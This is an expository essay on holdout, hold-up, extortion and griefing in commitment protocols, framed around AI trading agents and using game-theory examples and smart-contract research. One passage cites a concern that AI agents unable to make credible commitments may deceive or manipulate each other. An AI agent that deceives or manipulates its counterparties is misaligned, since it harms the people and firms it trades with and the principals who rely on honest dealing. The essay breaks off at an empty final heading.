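# Holdout and blackmail in multi-party commitment protocols for AI agents

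## Why committing first can expose a party

A commitment protocol is a set of steps by which several parties bind themselves to a joint plan. A party commits by doing anything that removes or penalises its own later choices, such as locking up money, signing, or deploying a program that acts automatically. Parties can rarely commit at the same instant. Usually one goes first, and the others see what it did before they decide, so they have a chance to exploit it. Economists know this problem from land purchases and supply contracts, and computer scientists know it from transactions that span several databases. It now also arises for AI agents, which are programs that negotiate, buy and sell on behalf of a person or firm (the agent's "principal").

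### A buyer and two suppliers

Suppose agent A has a job worth 100 to its principal. The job needs two suppliers, B and C. Each would spend 30 on its part, and one part without the other is worth nothing to A. Everyone knows these numbers. Doing the job creates a surplus of 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 for the three to divide.

A signs up B first and pays it a non-refundable 40, then negotiates with C. If the talks fail, neither A nor C gets anything more. If they succeed, A gets 100 minus C's price, and C gets its price minus 30. That leaves 70 to divide, and an equal split sets C's price at 65. A has then paid 105 for a job worth 100 and loses 5, while B gains 10 and C gains 35.

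A is right to agree to the 65. The 40 is a sunk cost, which A cannot recover whatever happens next, so refusing C would leave A at −40. The bargaining depends on each side's outside option (what it gets if the deal fails from this point on), and A's is zero whether it paid B 40 or 4.

If B's 40 is instead due only if C also signs, success with C is worth 60 to A rather than 100. Subtracting C's cost of 30 leaves 30 to divide, so C's price is 45 and A ends at +15. A does 20 better than when it paid B early, because the early payment added 40 to the sum A had to divide with C, and C took half of that 40.

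A party that commits first risks two distinct harms: losing what it has already invested, and getting only a small share of the remaining surplus. Depending on C's bargaining strength, it can suffer one without the other.

| C's share of the remaining surplus | A's result if it paid B in advance | A's result if it pays B only when C signs |
|---|---|---|
| None (A dictates the price) | +30 | +30 |
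| Half | −5 | +15 |
| All (C dictates the price) | −40 | 0 |

With the conditional payment, A cannot lose money, but the condition doesn't change who dictates the price. If C bargains hard enough, A still gets zero from a job that created 40. The sunk payment does A no harm if A can dictate C's price.

A competent A would foresee C's price of 65. Backward induction is the standard way to model this foresight. It solves the game from the last move to the first, with each party choosing its own best payoff at every step. C's price leaves 35 for A and B together. B needs 30, so they split the remaining 5 equally, which gives B 32.5 and leaves A with +2.5. This is the two-seller case of the model in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011), in which a developer buys adjoining plots one after another.

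With foresight, A avoids the loss, but B earns much less and some worthwhile jobs never start. If the job were worth 80, C would charge 55, leaving A only 25 to pay B, whose costs are 30. A would therefore drop a job that could have produced a total gain of 20. Any job worth more than 60 would cover both suppliers' costs, but A starts only those worth at least 90. In the model, if A can cancel with B when the talks with C fail, every job worth doing goes ahead. For a job worth 100, each supplier then charges about 43.3, and each of the three parties gains about 13.3.

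*Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem* (Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment with one buyer and two sellers. When the buyer dealt with the sellers in turn and the first sale stood regardless of the second, theory predicted an advantage for the second seller. In the experiment, any advantage went to the first seller, and most sellers said they would rather go first. However, unconditional contracts led to more delay and more failed deals. The 65 is therefore a poor forecast of how people split money, but the experiment gives some support to the worry that unconditional commitments make a deal fragile.

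### Tying the payments together

To make B's payment depend on C's signature, the parties usually use escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the assets and releases them when agreed conditions hold. The program is typically a smart contract, which runs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no one can secretly alter) and moves assets by fixed rules. Xue and Herlihy (2021) describe the usual pattern in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*. An owner transfers an asset to the program for a limited time, and the program passes it to the counterparty if the conditions hold by the deadline and otherwise refunds it. A could lock up 85 this way, 40 for B and 45 for C. Both payments would go out if both suppliers signed, and otherwise A would get everything back.

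A deal of this kind is atomic, a term from databases meaning that either every part takes effect or none does. According to *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019), no protocol can guarantee this among parties who may cheat. At most, it can ensure that those who follow it end up no worse off. The paper's running example is close to A's situation. A broker buys theatre tickets for 100 coins and resells them for 101, and she must not end up holding tickets she cannot sell. The tickets and the coins are on separate ledgers, and a program on one ledger cannot read the other, so some party has to relay what happened on each.

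Cryptographers also use "commitment" in a narrower sense. A hash is a short string that is easy to compute from a piece of data but infeasible to reverse. In a hash commitment, B publishes the hash of its price today and reveals the price tomorrow, and anyone can then check that B did not change it in between. B would add some random digits before hashing so that C could not find the price by hashing every plausible one. This binds B only to a piece of information. B cannot change the price, but it can decline to reveal it, and no money moves in either case.

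### Hold-up, holdout, extortion and griefing

Four words recur in the literature on these problems, and people often use them loosely.

- *Hold-up* is renegotiating terms after the other side has sunk a cost that is worth little outside the deal. In an American case of 1882, an ice company refused to deliver at the contract price to a brewer whose beer would spoil without ice, and the brewer agreed to pay more.
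- *Holdout* is withholding a consent that the whole deal needs, in order to obtain a larger share. C holds out if it stays away from the table until B has A's money.
- *Extortion*, or blackmail, is demanding payment under threat of an action that harms the victim and does not itself benefit the threatener. A stranger's agent might demand 10 from A and threaten to flood A's servers with junk requests.
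- *Griefing* is making another party's locked assets sit idle, at little or no cost to oneself. Alice escrows tokens for 48 hours to swap them with Bob, Bob walks off, and Alice has to wait out the 48 hours.

The brewer's case comes from *Holdups and Holdouts*, where Miceli and Segerson (2011) argue that hold-up and holdout have the same cause. In both, a party commits resources it cannot get back and only then bargains over the price of something it still needs. They differ in the number of suppliers, since one is enough for a hold-up but a holdout takes at least two.

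They illustrate the overlap between hold-up and holdout with *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, a 1970 New York case in which neighbours sued to shut down a dusty cement plant. The plant had more than $45 million in assets and provided 300 jobs, while the estimated damages were $185,000. With a right to close the plant, the neighbours could have demanded more money because the owner had already invested in it (hold-up). The owner would also have needed every neighbour's agreement, so each could have waited to be the last to settle (holdout). The court ordered damages instead. A's payment to B corresponds to the investment in the plant, which is why C's 65 looks like both hold-up and holdout.

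Extortion is harder to separate from ordinary hard bargaining. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* sets out some conditions: giving in must leave the victim worse off than if the threatener had let things take their normal course, and carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off too. C's refusal to sell below 65 does not meet these conditions, because A is no worse off than if C did not exist. The threat from the agent with the junk requests does. But the test depends on what counts as the normal course. If C has sold the same service to everybody else for 35, A and C will disagree about whether the demand for 65 is a threat or just a price.

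*4-Swap* (2025) notes that griefing can harm either side of a token swap, depending on who leaves and when. The griefer need not be malicious. Bob may back out because the market price of Alice's tokens fell while he was still free to leave. Xue and Herlihy think this risk cannot be removed completely, because once one party escrows the first asset, all the others can leave before putting up anything that could be used to compensate that party. But a protocol can make the first exposure small, so that Alice risks having 1 token frozen instead of 100.

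### Binding an asset and binding a strategy

So far, going first has only done harm, but in much of game theory it is an advantage. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of two competing firms, the firm that can commit to its output before its rival chooses earns more than it would if both chose at once. The economist Thomas Schelling made a general case that committing first helps in bargaining. In the central example of *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for it. The buyer would now rather walk away than pay a higher price, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling argues that if everyone could make binding offers this easily, whoever made the first one would win.

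The same trick works for A, even after it has paid B. Suppose A puts 70 into a smart contract that hands the money to a stranger if A ever pays C more than 35. At any price above 35, A now does better by abandoning the job. C accepts 35 because it gains 5 that way and nothing otherwise, and A ends at 100 − 40 − 35 = +25 instead of −5.

A's two commitments had opposite effects. The payment to B committed an asset, which means giving up something of value before the others have bound themselves. It left A free to accept whatever terms C proposed next, and C's price depended on that freedom. The bond removed that freedom by committing A to a strategy, which means fixing in advance how one will respond to the others, so that they have the last real choice. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law and says that the committed party leaves the "last clear chance" to the other side.

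C can also bind itself first. If it visibly binds itself to accept nothing below 95, A pays 95 and ends at −35, which is still better than abandoning the job. If both bind themselves before either hears of the other's move, they can't agree on a price, so the job fails and A loses its 40. Schelling describes the same accident with two final offers that cross in the post.

He also points out that the seller can undermine the bet on the house by offering the outsider who holds it a modest sum to call it off. A smart contract that nobody can amend prevents this, because the seller then has nobody to pay.

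A threat is a commitment to a strategy that the threatener would rather not carry out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) models it as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then accepts or punishes. Punishing leaves the threatener worse off than accepting, so the threat is not credible by itself. Ellsberg lists ways to make it credible, including binding oneself irrevocably and putting up a forfeit. A's bond of 70 is such a forfeit. An extortionist could post the same bond, although A's seems harmless because A uses it to resist a high price.

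The same tool can also protect whoever goes first. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) treats escrowed deposits as a way for a player to commit to a plan that specifies its response to each thing the others might do. Players who can commit this way can reach outcomes that are good for all of them and that would otherwise fail because someone would gain by deviating. Paying B only if C signs is a simple plan of this kind. A still deposits its 40 first, but where the money goes now depends on whether C signs.

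### Why the question arises for AI agents

Agents from different firms can already find and call one another. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Agent2Agent, a protocol supported by more than 150 organisations, in which each agent has a published card stating its identity and capabilities. The paper also cites researchers who expect agents to trade faster, and on a larger scale, than people can directly oversee. If so, C may name its price without any person watching.

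Many of these trades will be between strangers. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that ordinary contract law fails here because nobody can take an agent to court, and it proposes a smart contract that serves as agreement, escrow and court. (It may be possible to sue the firm behind the agent, but only if one can find it, and a lawsuit would be much slower than the trade.) *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises the safety concern that agents which cannot make credible commitments may have more reason to deceive or manipulate each other. It proposes letting agents negotiate and sign their own contracts.

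It is less clear whether the ability to bind oneself by code would favour cooperation or threats. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, leans towards cooperation, because an agent often needs the other side's help to prove that it has bound itself. A trading partner has reason to give that help, while the target of a threat has good reason not to listen. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but may be too crude for complicated trade agreements. Smart contracts are uncomfortably similar to these devices. Their code is public and their rules are fixed, so an agent can verify a threat written into one without the target's help.

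## Hold-up after a sunk investment

In the example with two suppliers, agent A sank a fixed sum, the 40 it paid to B. In most deals, the party that goes first also chooses how much to sink, and it will sink less if it expects someone else to take part of the return. Much of the damage from hold-up is therefore lost investment, which can occur even if nobody demands a higher price.

### Why the investor spends too little

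Suppose a seller spends *i* tailoring a product to one buyer. The product is then worth *v(i)* to that buyer and nothing to anyone else, and making it costs nothing further. Together the two gain *v(i) − i*. This total is largest where one more unit of spending adds one unit of value, or *v′(i) = 1*.

Now suppose they settle the price only after the seller has spent the money, and they split the value equally. The seller ends up with *v(i)/2 − i*, because its spending is sunk and does not affect the split. It stops spending where *v′(i) = 2*, since it keeps only half of the value it adds.

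Suppose *v(i) = 20√i*. The efficient choice is to spend 100, where *v′(i) = 10/√i* equals 1. This makes a product worth 200 and leaves a total gain of 100. A seller who expects an equal split spends only 25, because if it spent 100, its half of the 200 would only repay what it spent. The product is then worth 100 and the total gain is 75, of which the buyer gets 50 and the seller 25. The buyer also loses from this and would willingly promise the seller a larger share beforehand, but would have no reason to keep that promise once the seller had spent the money.

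Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, call the sum at risk an "appropriable quasi-rent". They imagine a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers all costs. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would be worth $1,000 a day elsewhere, so the owner will leave it in place for anything above $2,500. The remaining $3,000 is the quasi-rent. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, so the first publisher can take only $2,000 of the quasi-rent, the difference between the two offers.

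The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A daily newspaper can't wait for a court to rule, so a threat to withdraw the press is strong even when it is plainly illegal. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses, whereas book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

Reputation offers some protection. If a buyer pays enough above cost, the supplier has more to lose in future business than it could gain by cheating once. But if both know which deal will be their last, this protection fails by backward induction. The supplier will cheat in the last deal, so the buyer has nothing to offer it for behaving well in the one before, and so on back to the first. Two agents that expect to trade only once face the same problem as in a last deal, unless others will hear how they behaved.

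### Merging the two firms

Klein and colleagues expect one firm to own both assets when the appropriable quasi-rent is large. They argue that contracts get more expensive as the quasi-rent grows, while the cost of running both assets in one firm does not rise in the same way. The economist Oliver Williamson developed a similar theory in the 1970s, in which hold-up arises when investments are worth less outside the relationship and contracts do not specify who gets the resulting surplus.

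The standard example is the merger of General Motors with Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. Fisher had to install specialised stamping machines, and the exclusive contract kept GM from threatening to buy elsewhere once it had done so. The contract also left GM dependent on Fisher, so it set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, capped it at what Fisher charged other customers, and sent price disputes to arbitration.

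"Cost" here excluded interest on capital, so the 17.6 per cent margin had to cover it. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply. A factory that sells twice as many bodies earns twice the margin on much the same capital, and GM came to think the price far too high. In Klein and colleagues' account, Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's, and GM bought the rest of the company in 1926 to escape.

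Ronald Coase, whose 1937 work founded the theory of why firms exist, rejected this story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He argued that no hold-up had taken place, because GM had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919 and Fisher had in fact built new plants close to GM's. Klein's *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988) had presented the hold-up argument as an extension of Coase's own work. Klein was still writing about the contract in 2008.

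The 1978 article does mention the 60 per cent stake, but says that the Fisher brothers kept control. Even so, an owner of 60 per cent has a claim on 60 cents of every dollar it overpays, so the supposed hold-up is much less costly to it. The case is therefore weak evidence that hold-up causes mergers. The contract's terms support the narrower point that a clause protecting one side's investment can leave the other side exposed.

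Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, offer a reason why firms do not always merge to avoid hold-up. They point out that a supplier's owner who becomes an employee is as self-interested as before. In their theory, a merger changes who decides what the contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher and a printer agreed on one print run and the publisher now wants another. The owner of the press decides whether to print it and can charge for agreeing. A publisher that buys the press gains this power, but the printer loses it and so has less reason to invest in the business.

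Suppose making the tailored product takes both a machine and the seller's know-how. A seller who owns the machine can make the product without the buyer and sell it to someone else at half its value. The seller is therefore sure of half the value and gets half of the rest by bargaining, which makes three quarters in total. It then invests 56.25, and the total gain is 93.75. If the buyer owns the machine, neither can make the product without the other, so they split its whole value equally and the seller goes back to investing 25. But the buyer may also have investments to make, and those shrink when the seller owns the machine. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should go where it does the least damage to investment overall. Some underinvestment remains even then, and a merger is a drastic step for a single job.

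### Fixing the terms in advance

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which Apple buys phone glass from Corning. The glass is worth 32 to Apple, or 40 if Apple first spends 5 on its phone. Producing it costs Corning 16, or 10 if Corning first spends 5 on its process. Both investments are worth making, and together they bring the total gain to 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = 20. But if the firms split the gains equally afterwards, Apple recovers only 4 of its 5 and Corning only 3, so neither invests and the total gain is 16. A contract can sometimes reduce this loss.

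A fixed price solves this problem if the firms don't renegotiate it. At a price of 25, Corning keeps the full 6 it saves and Apple keeps the full 8 it adds, so both invest. This example is an easy case because the glass is always worth more than it costs. When the cost could exceed the value, a fixed price commits the firms to some trades they will later want to cancel, which leads them to bargain again.

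In 1995, Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt proposed an option contract, which here would let Corning choose whether to deliver. Apple pays a basic fee either way and an extra price on delivery, say 15.50. If Corning has not invested, delivery costs it 16, so it would rather not deliver at that price. Apple wants the glass and raises the price, but only to 16, so Corning gains nothing beyond the fee. If Corning has invested, it delivers at a cost of 10 and gains 5.50, more than the 5 it spent on the investment. The option price thus sets Corning's reward for investing, and Apple keeps the full benefit of its own investment.

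Apple can refuse to go above 16 because the old terms stand until one side shows the court a new offer signed by the other. Corning can ask for more, but Apple need not sign. The contract also needs a court that can tell whether Corning delivered. (Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz later found in a laboratory experiment that option contracts can help even when people are free to renegotiate.)

Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein showed in 1996 that ordinary remedies for breach can also lead a party to invest the right amount. Suppose a seller can invest to lower its cost per unit, the contract is for 10 units, and a court will order delivery if asked. In good times the parties want 12 units. The seller keeps the full saving on 10 and, after bargaining, half the saving on the extra 2, so it is rewarded as if it were making 11. In bad times they want only 8. The seller could insist on making all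 10, so the buyer has to pay it to cancel 2, and after bargaining the seller is rewarded as if it were making 9. If good and bad times are equally likely, the seller is rewarded for 10 units on average and makes 10 on average, so it invests the right amount.

Damages can also encourage too much investment. If the party that breaks the contract must repay whatever the investor spent relying on it, the investor has little reason to limit its spending on a deal that may fall through.

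### When the investment benefits the other side

These contracts work because each party's investment lowers its own cost or raises its own value. With the tailored product, the seller's investment benefits the buyer instead. Under a fixed price, the seller receives the same amount however good the product is, so it spends nothing on improving it. An option to deliver at a set price has the same defect.

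A looser contract is still worse than none. Suppose the parties fix the terms for half the trade and leave the other half to later bargaining. Quality affects the seller's income only through the open half, where the seller gets half the value it adds. It therefore keeps a quarter of the total value it adds, so it spends 6.25, and the total gain is 43.75. The seller spends less as the contract settles more of the trade. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch proved more generally in 1999 that a contract may do no better than none if investments mostly benefit the other party and the parties can't rule out renegotiation.

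The result depends on whether the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the contract lets the buyer take the product for 200 or decline it, and the terms can't be changed. The seller spends 100, the least it takes to make a product worth 200, and the buyer accepts. (A price slightly below 200 would give the buyer a reason to accept, and the seller could pay a fee at the start to share the gain.) If they can renegotiate, the buyer declines the product, although it is worth 200, and asks for a lower price. Nobody else wants the product, so they settle on a price of 100, and a seller who foresees this spends only 25 on making it.

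| Arrangement for the tailored product | Seller spends | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, agreed afterwards | 25 | 75 |
| Price fixed in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Half the trade fixed in advance | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| Seller owns the machine and could sell elsewhere at half value | 56.25 | 93.75 |
| Buyer may take it for 200, no renegotiation | 100 | 100 |
| Buyer may take it for 200, renegotiation possible | 25 | 75 |

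Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that the parties' freedom to tear up a contract and sign another severely limits the price revisions they can build into it. Kultti (2005) explains in the lecture notes *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2* that parties who can foresee where renegotiation will lead could have written that outcome into the original contract. In that case, the freedom to renegotiate gives them nothing new, and it hurts them by ruling out every contract that works only if they stick to it.

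### Using code to rule out renegotiation

Courts could in principle enforce honest changes to a contract and strike down those obtained by hold-up, but they have trouble telling the two apart. In *Alaska Packers v. Domenico*, a company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents a salmon. Once in Alaska, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents. A trial court upheld the new wage in 1901, and an appeal court rejected it a year later. Later research found evidence of both an honest change and hold-up. The fishermen may honestly have thought the company's nets inadequate, but they had also just met other crews earning twice as much.

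Holden and Malani argue that smart contracts let the parties protect themselves from hold-up. (Malani advised a blockchain company and both had consulted for a startup, but they say these ties have no bearing on the question.) Their main example uses a mechanism that Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey devised in 1994. After both firms have had the chance to invest, Apple makes Corning a single offer. Corning can accept it or demand a default trade, in which it receives 23⅓ and must supply the glass with probability 5/6.

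If Corning has invested, the default trade gives it 23⅓ − (5/6 × 10) − 5 = 10. If it has not, the trade also gives it 23⅓ − (5/6 × 16) = 10. Corning is therefore indifferent between investing and not investing, and a small change in the terms would make it prefer to invest. Apple offers the least that Corning will accept, which is 25 for the whole unit. Apple keeps the rest, including all of the 8 that its own investment adds, so it invests too and the total gain is 20.

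This arrangement fails if Apple can make a second offer or ignore Corning's demand for the default trade. A penalty could deter Apple from doing either, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss. A penalty paid to Corning would also distort Corning's incentives. If the money goes to an outsider instead, Apple and Corning would both rather cancel the penalty and share what they save.

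Holden and Malani propose a program that, if Apple makes a second offer, sends the penalty to randomly generated accounts and publishes their keys so that anyone on the network can take the money. Unlike the bet in Schelling's house example, this penalty has no recipient known in advance who could be paid to cancel it. If a court orders Corning to compensate Apple for the penalty, the program can add the same amount to what Apple pays.

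The Apple example is a weak test, because an enforced fixed price would also produce the full gain of 20 with these numbers. The tailored product is a better test, because a ban on renegotiation is worth 25 in that case and no contract that the parties can renegotiate achieves the same.

The parties could get around the ban with a side agreement. For example, the buyer could decline the product at 200, as the contract allows, and have a sister company buy it for 100. Holden and Malani consider a subtler version, in which the parties honour the first contract and hide the discount in the price of their next one. The program could penalise any later deal at a lower price, but that would also punish an honest price cut after costs had fallen. They suggest giving the program access to both parties' messages and bank accounts, but concede that it would still miss conversations in person. AI agents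 that communicate only through logged channels would be easier to monitor than Apple's staff, but their principals could still make side agreements by phone.

Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, doubts that a blockchain can prevent renegotiation when the stakes are high enough for the parties to pay to go to court. Gans thinks renegotiation poses little danger in small trades between strangers, because two parties who could not enforce the original sale could not easily enforce a side deal either. A ban written in code may therefore work best in small, anonymous trades, where the least money is at risk.

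If a ban on renegotiation holds, it also blocks changes that both sides want for good reasons. Suppose the seller has spent 100 and an unforeseen event halves the product's value to 100. The buyer declines to pay 200, nobody may lower the price, and the seller loses its 100. With renegotiation allowed, the seller would have spent only 25, and the parties would still have gained 25 between them. The ban therefore gains them 25 in normal times and costs them 125 after such a surprise, so it pays only if the chance of a surprise is below one in six. Holden and Malani accept this trade-off and recommend a complete ban only when the expected cost of hold-up exceeds that of inflexibility.

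They also concede that the program would not let Apple undo a mistake. If Apple sends a draft by accident, that draft is its one offer. And the penalty works only if the program can access enough of Apple's money to cover it.

### What the program cannot check

Even a perfectly binding program needs a way to verify that the parties did what they promised. Gans separates the cost of checking this for oneself from the cost of proving it to an outsider. Suppose Alice's task costs her 30. Bob can spend 8 to check on her and challenge her if she hasn't done it. If challenged, she must either spend 10 to prove she did the work or pay Bob 50. Skipping the work saves her 30 but costs her an extra 40 whenever Bob checks, so he has to check at least three-quarters of the time, at an average cost of 6. If Bob has a similar task and Alice checks on him, the deal must create at least 72 to cover 60 of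 work and 12 of checking.

A shared ledger can make checking cheaper, but in Gans's analysis nothing in the technology reduces the cost of proof. If that cost rose above 20, Alice would skip the work even if Bob always checked. It also matters who holds the proof. If a program pays Bob when Alice uploads a document that exists only if he did his job, Alice saves money by not uploading it. The program works only if Bob holds proof that he did the work, or Alice holds proof that he didn't.

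For goods sent abroad, a delivery receipt from the shipping company can trigger payment from escrow, but it does not show their quality. Gans suggests that sensors, or a machine-learning model that judges the evidence much as a court would, could help in some cases. For the rest, Gans adapts a mechanism that makes lying expensive. In the example, a good product costs the seller 10 to make and is worth 30 to the buyer. If the seller cheats, the product costs 5 to make and is worth nothing. The price is 15. The buyer reports whether the product is good. If the buyer calls it bad and the seller agrees, the buyer returns it and the seller pays 6 in compensation.

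If the seller disputes the complaint, the buyer pays the seller a fine of 6 and then chooses between keeping the product for 10 and returning it for 6 in compensation. If the buyer returns it, the seller also pays 12 to an outsider. A buyer who complained about a good product will want to keep it, and so pays 16 in total instead of 15. A seller who disputes a justified complaint pays a net 12 instead of 6. Neither gains by lying, so the seller ships the good product. The program doesn't need to assess quality, because it only moves money and records whether the buyer returned the product.

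The mechanism assumes that buyer and seller agree on what the product is worth. Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that even a tiny honest disagreement can destroy the incentive to tell the truth in three-stage mechanisms like this one. Their later laboratory tests were more encouraging. Performance fell in proportion to how much the two sides' information differed, and the variant closest to Gans's mechanism did well.

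## Holdout when everyone must agree

A single supplier can hold up a buyer only after the buyer has invested in the deal. A plan that needs several consents is more exposed, because any one party can destroy the whole gain by refusing, however small its own contribution. In land assembly, the classic case, a developer who needs three plots for a shopping centre cannot build it on two, so each owner has a veto. Miceli and Segerson note that private developers often buy through secret agents to hide the size of the project from the owners for as long as possible.

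### How the order of sale divides the gain

Suppose a project is worth 100 to a developer who needs plots from Dora, Emil and Fay and approaches them in that order. A plot is worth nothing to its owner, and nothing to the developer without the other two. The developer bargains with each owner separately by the Nash rule. Under this rule, two parties choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. When they are dividing a fixed sum, each gets half.

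If payments are final as soon as the developer makes them, Fay does best. By the time the developer reaches her, its payments to Dora and Emil are sunk, so it splits the full 100 with her and she gets 50. The developer foresees this when it talks to Emil, so they split the remaining 50 and he gets 25. That leaves 25 to split with Dora, so she and the developer get 12.5 each. If the talks with Fay broke down, the developer would lose the 37.5 it had already paid.

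Now suppose nobody gets paid unless all three sell. The developer subtracts what it has promised Dora and Emil from the 100 before it bargains with Fay. If it has promised them 75, Fay gets half of the remaining 25. Each unit the developer promises Emil costs it only half a unit, because Fay's price falls by the other half. A unit promised to Dora costs it a quarter of a unit. The developer has little reason to resist these early demands, and the Nash rule gives Dora 50, Emil 25 and Fay 12.5, while the developer still gets 12.5.

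Conditional payment removes the developer's risk of loss and reverses which owners gain more and which gain less, but it does not raise the developer's share. A developer who had to spend 20 on planning before approaching anyone would therefore never start, and the four parties would forgo a net gain of 80.

That unchanged 12.5 depends on the bargaining rule. Miceli and Segerson solve for all the conditional prices at once, with each pair taking the other prices as given. Each unit promised to Emil then costs the developer a full unit, and all four parties get 25. Pairs who foresaw the later prices but insisted on equal gains would also arrive at 25. With 25 to gain, the developer would spend the 20 and go ahead. With ten owners, the developer would get about 0.1 under the Nash rule and 9.1 under the equal split.

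| Payments | Dora (first) | Emil | Fay (last) | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final as made | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Conditional on all three sales, Nash rule with foresight | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Conditional on all three sales, prices solved together | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Final payments do more damage when the owners value their plots. Suppose there are three owners, and each plot is worth 10 to its owner and still worth nothing to the developer on its own. By Miceli and Segerson's formula, the developer starts only if the project is worth at least 70, although any project worth more than 30 should go ahead. The threshold roughly doubles with each extra owner, so with ten owners the project must be worth at least 10,230, although any project worth more than 100 should go ahead. Conditional payments remove this obstacle, as they did with two suppliers.

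The developer also has less reason to improve the project beforehand, because with three owners and final payments it keeps only an eighth of any value it adds. If spending *i* makes the project worth 20√*i*, as with the tailored product discussed earlier, efficient spending is 100, but the developer spends about 1.6.

### Delay in theory and in the laboratory

When payments are final, Fay's place in the queue is worth four times as much as Dora's, so every owner has a reason to stall. Cai (2000), in *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information*, modelled one party that bargains with the others one at a time and pays them through binding cash offers, with no final deadline. Patient parties may take a long time to agree even though everyone knows what the deal is worth to everyone else. The possible delay grows quickly with the number of parties, and if there are many, they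 may never agree.

*Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining* (Cai, 2003) lets the developer leave a stubborn owner and talk to another, but still finds wasteful delay in some equilibria, though not in others. The longest delay grows roughly with the square of the number of players, so doubling the number could quadruple it. The theory shows that rational, well-informed parties can waste time in this way, but not how often they will.

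*Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reviewed earlier laboratory studies and found that land assembly failed in 9.8 per cent of cases on average, with a range from zero to 59.4 per cent. Sellers often asked for more than their land was worth to them, and those who held out earned more. The studies differ a good deal in design. *A Laboratory Study of Holdout and Efficiency in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues), for example, ran six versions that varied the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and the cost of delay.

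The predicted reversal between Dora and Fay has less experimental support. In the experiment by Swope and colleagues, the last seller did not come out ahead under final payments, nor did the first seller under conditional payments. Sellers did bargain more aggressively when the buyer dealt with them one at a time rather than together. Delay cost the subjects nothing, which probably encouraged them to hold out.

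Conditional payment did well in a 2015 experiment by the economists Kitchens and Roomets, which DeSantis and colleagues describe. Buyers dealt with four sellers in turn, and everyone knew all the values and prices. In one version, contracts were conditional, so any seller who walked away cancelled every earlier sale. In another, sales were final, but the buyer could force a sale by paying a court fee equal to a quarter of the available gain. Total gains in the two versions differed by only 1.5 per cent, so a buyer with conditional contracts had little need for the power to force a sale.

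### Binding everyone at the same moment

In the conditional version of the example, Dora gained because she fixed her price before Fay began to bargain. Duffie and Wang (2026), in *Smart Contracting in Network Markets*, propose a protocol in which no price becomes binding before the others. It has three steps:

1. The parties bargain in pairs, and one proposes terms to the other. The developer might offer Dora, Emil and Fay 25 each.
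2. Each firm that receives a proposal can give it a "greenlight". A greenlight alone creates no contract.
3. Once every proposal has a greenlight, a smart contract converts them all into binding contracts. If even one is missing, none of them binds.

Duffie and Wang prove that this eliminates hold-up. In every equilibrium their theorem covers, the firms agree immediately on contracts that maximise the total gain. The applications they name include land assembly, trading through dealers, and purchases that need a lender. A 2025 version of the paper covers networks without loops, such as a developer linked to several owners or a chain of traders. For these networks, they find that every firm gains the same amount, which would be 25 each in the example.

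Fay can still veto the deal under this protocol. But when she decides whether to do so, the developer has not yet paid or promised anyone anything, so Fay has no sunk payment to exploit, and Dora has no fixed price that reduces Fay's share. Refusing only delays a deal from which Fay would gain as much as anyone else.

Agreements that are less fully conditional can fail. *Efficient Contracting in Network Financial Markets*, an earlier paper on bargaining between pairs of traders, gives conditions under which contingent contracts lead to efficient results, and counterexamples for less contingent arrangements. *Multilateral Bargaining in Networks* examines players who buy out their neighbours with upfront payments. If everyone is linked to everyone else, or the links form a circle, there is an equilibrium without strategic delay. Strategic delay is common in other networks, such as one in which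 a developer is linked to three owners who do not deal with one another.

The greenlight theorem rests on two strong assumptions. One is that the firms use Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state of the talks and not on how they got there. This excludes an owner who refuses an offer today because accepting would ruin a reputation for stubbornness. Avner Shaked showed in the 1980s that without this restriction, three patient players who take turns making offers and must all agree can sustain any division of the gain. Agents that keep long records of each other's conduct might well use strategies that depend on past behaviour.

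The other assumption is complete information, meaning that all the firms know what the deal is worth to each of them. The theorem also assumes that a program can put all the contracts into effect together, which is a separate technical problem. The protocol cannot help with costs that the developer sinks before the bargaining starts. A developer with a share of 25 would still refuse to spend 30 on planning, although the project would leave a net gain of 70.

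### What private information does to the theorem

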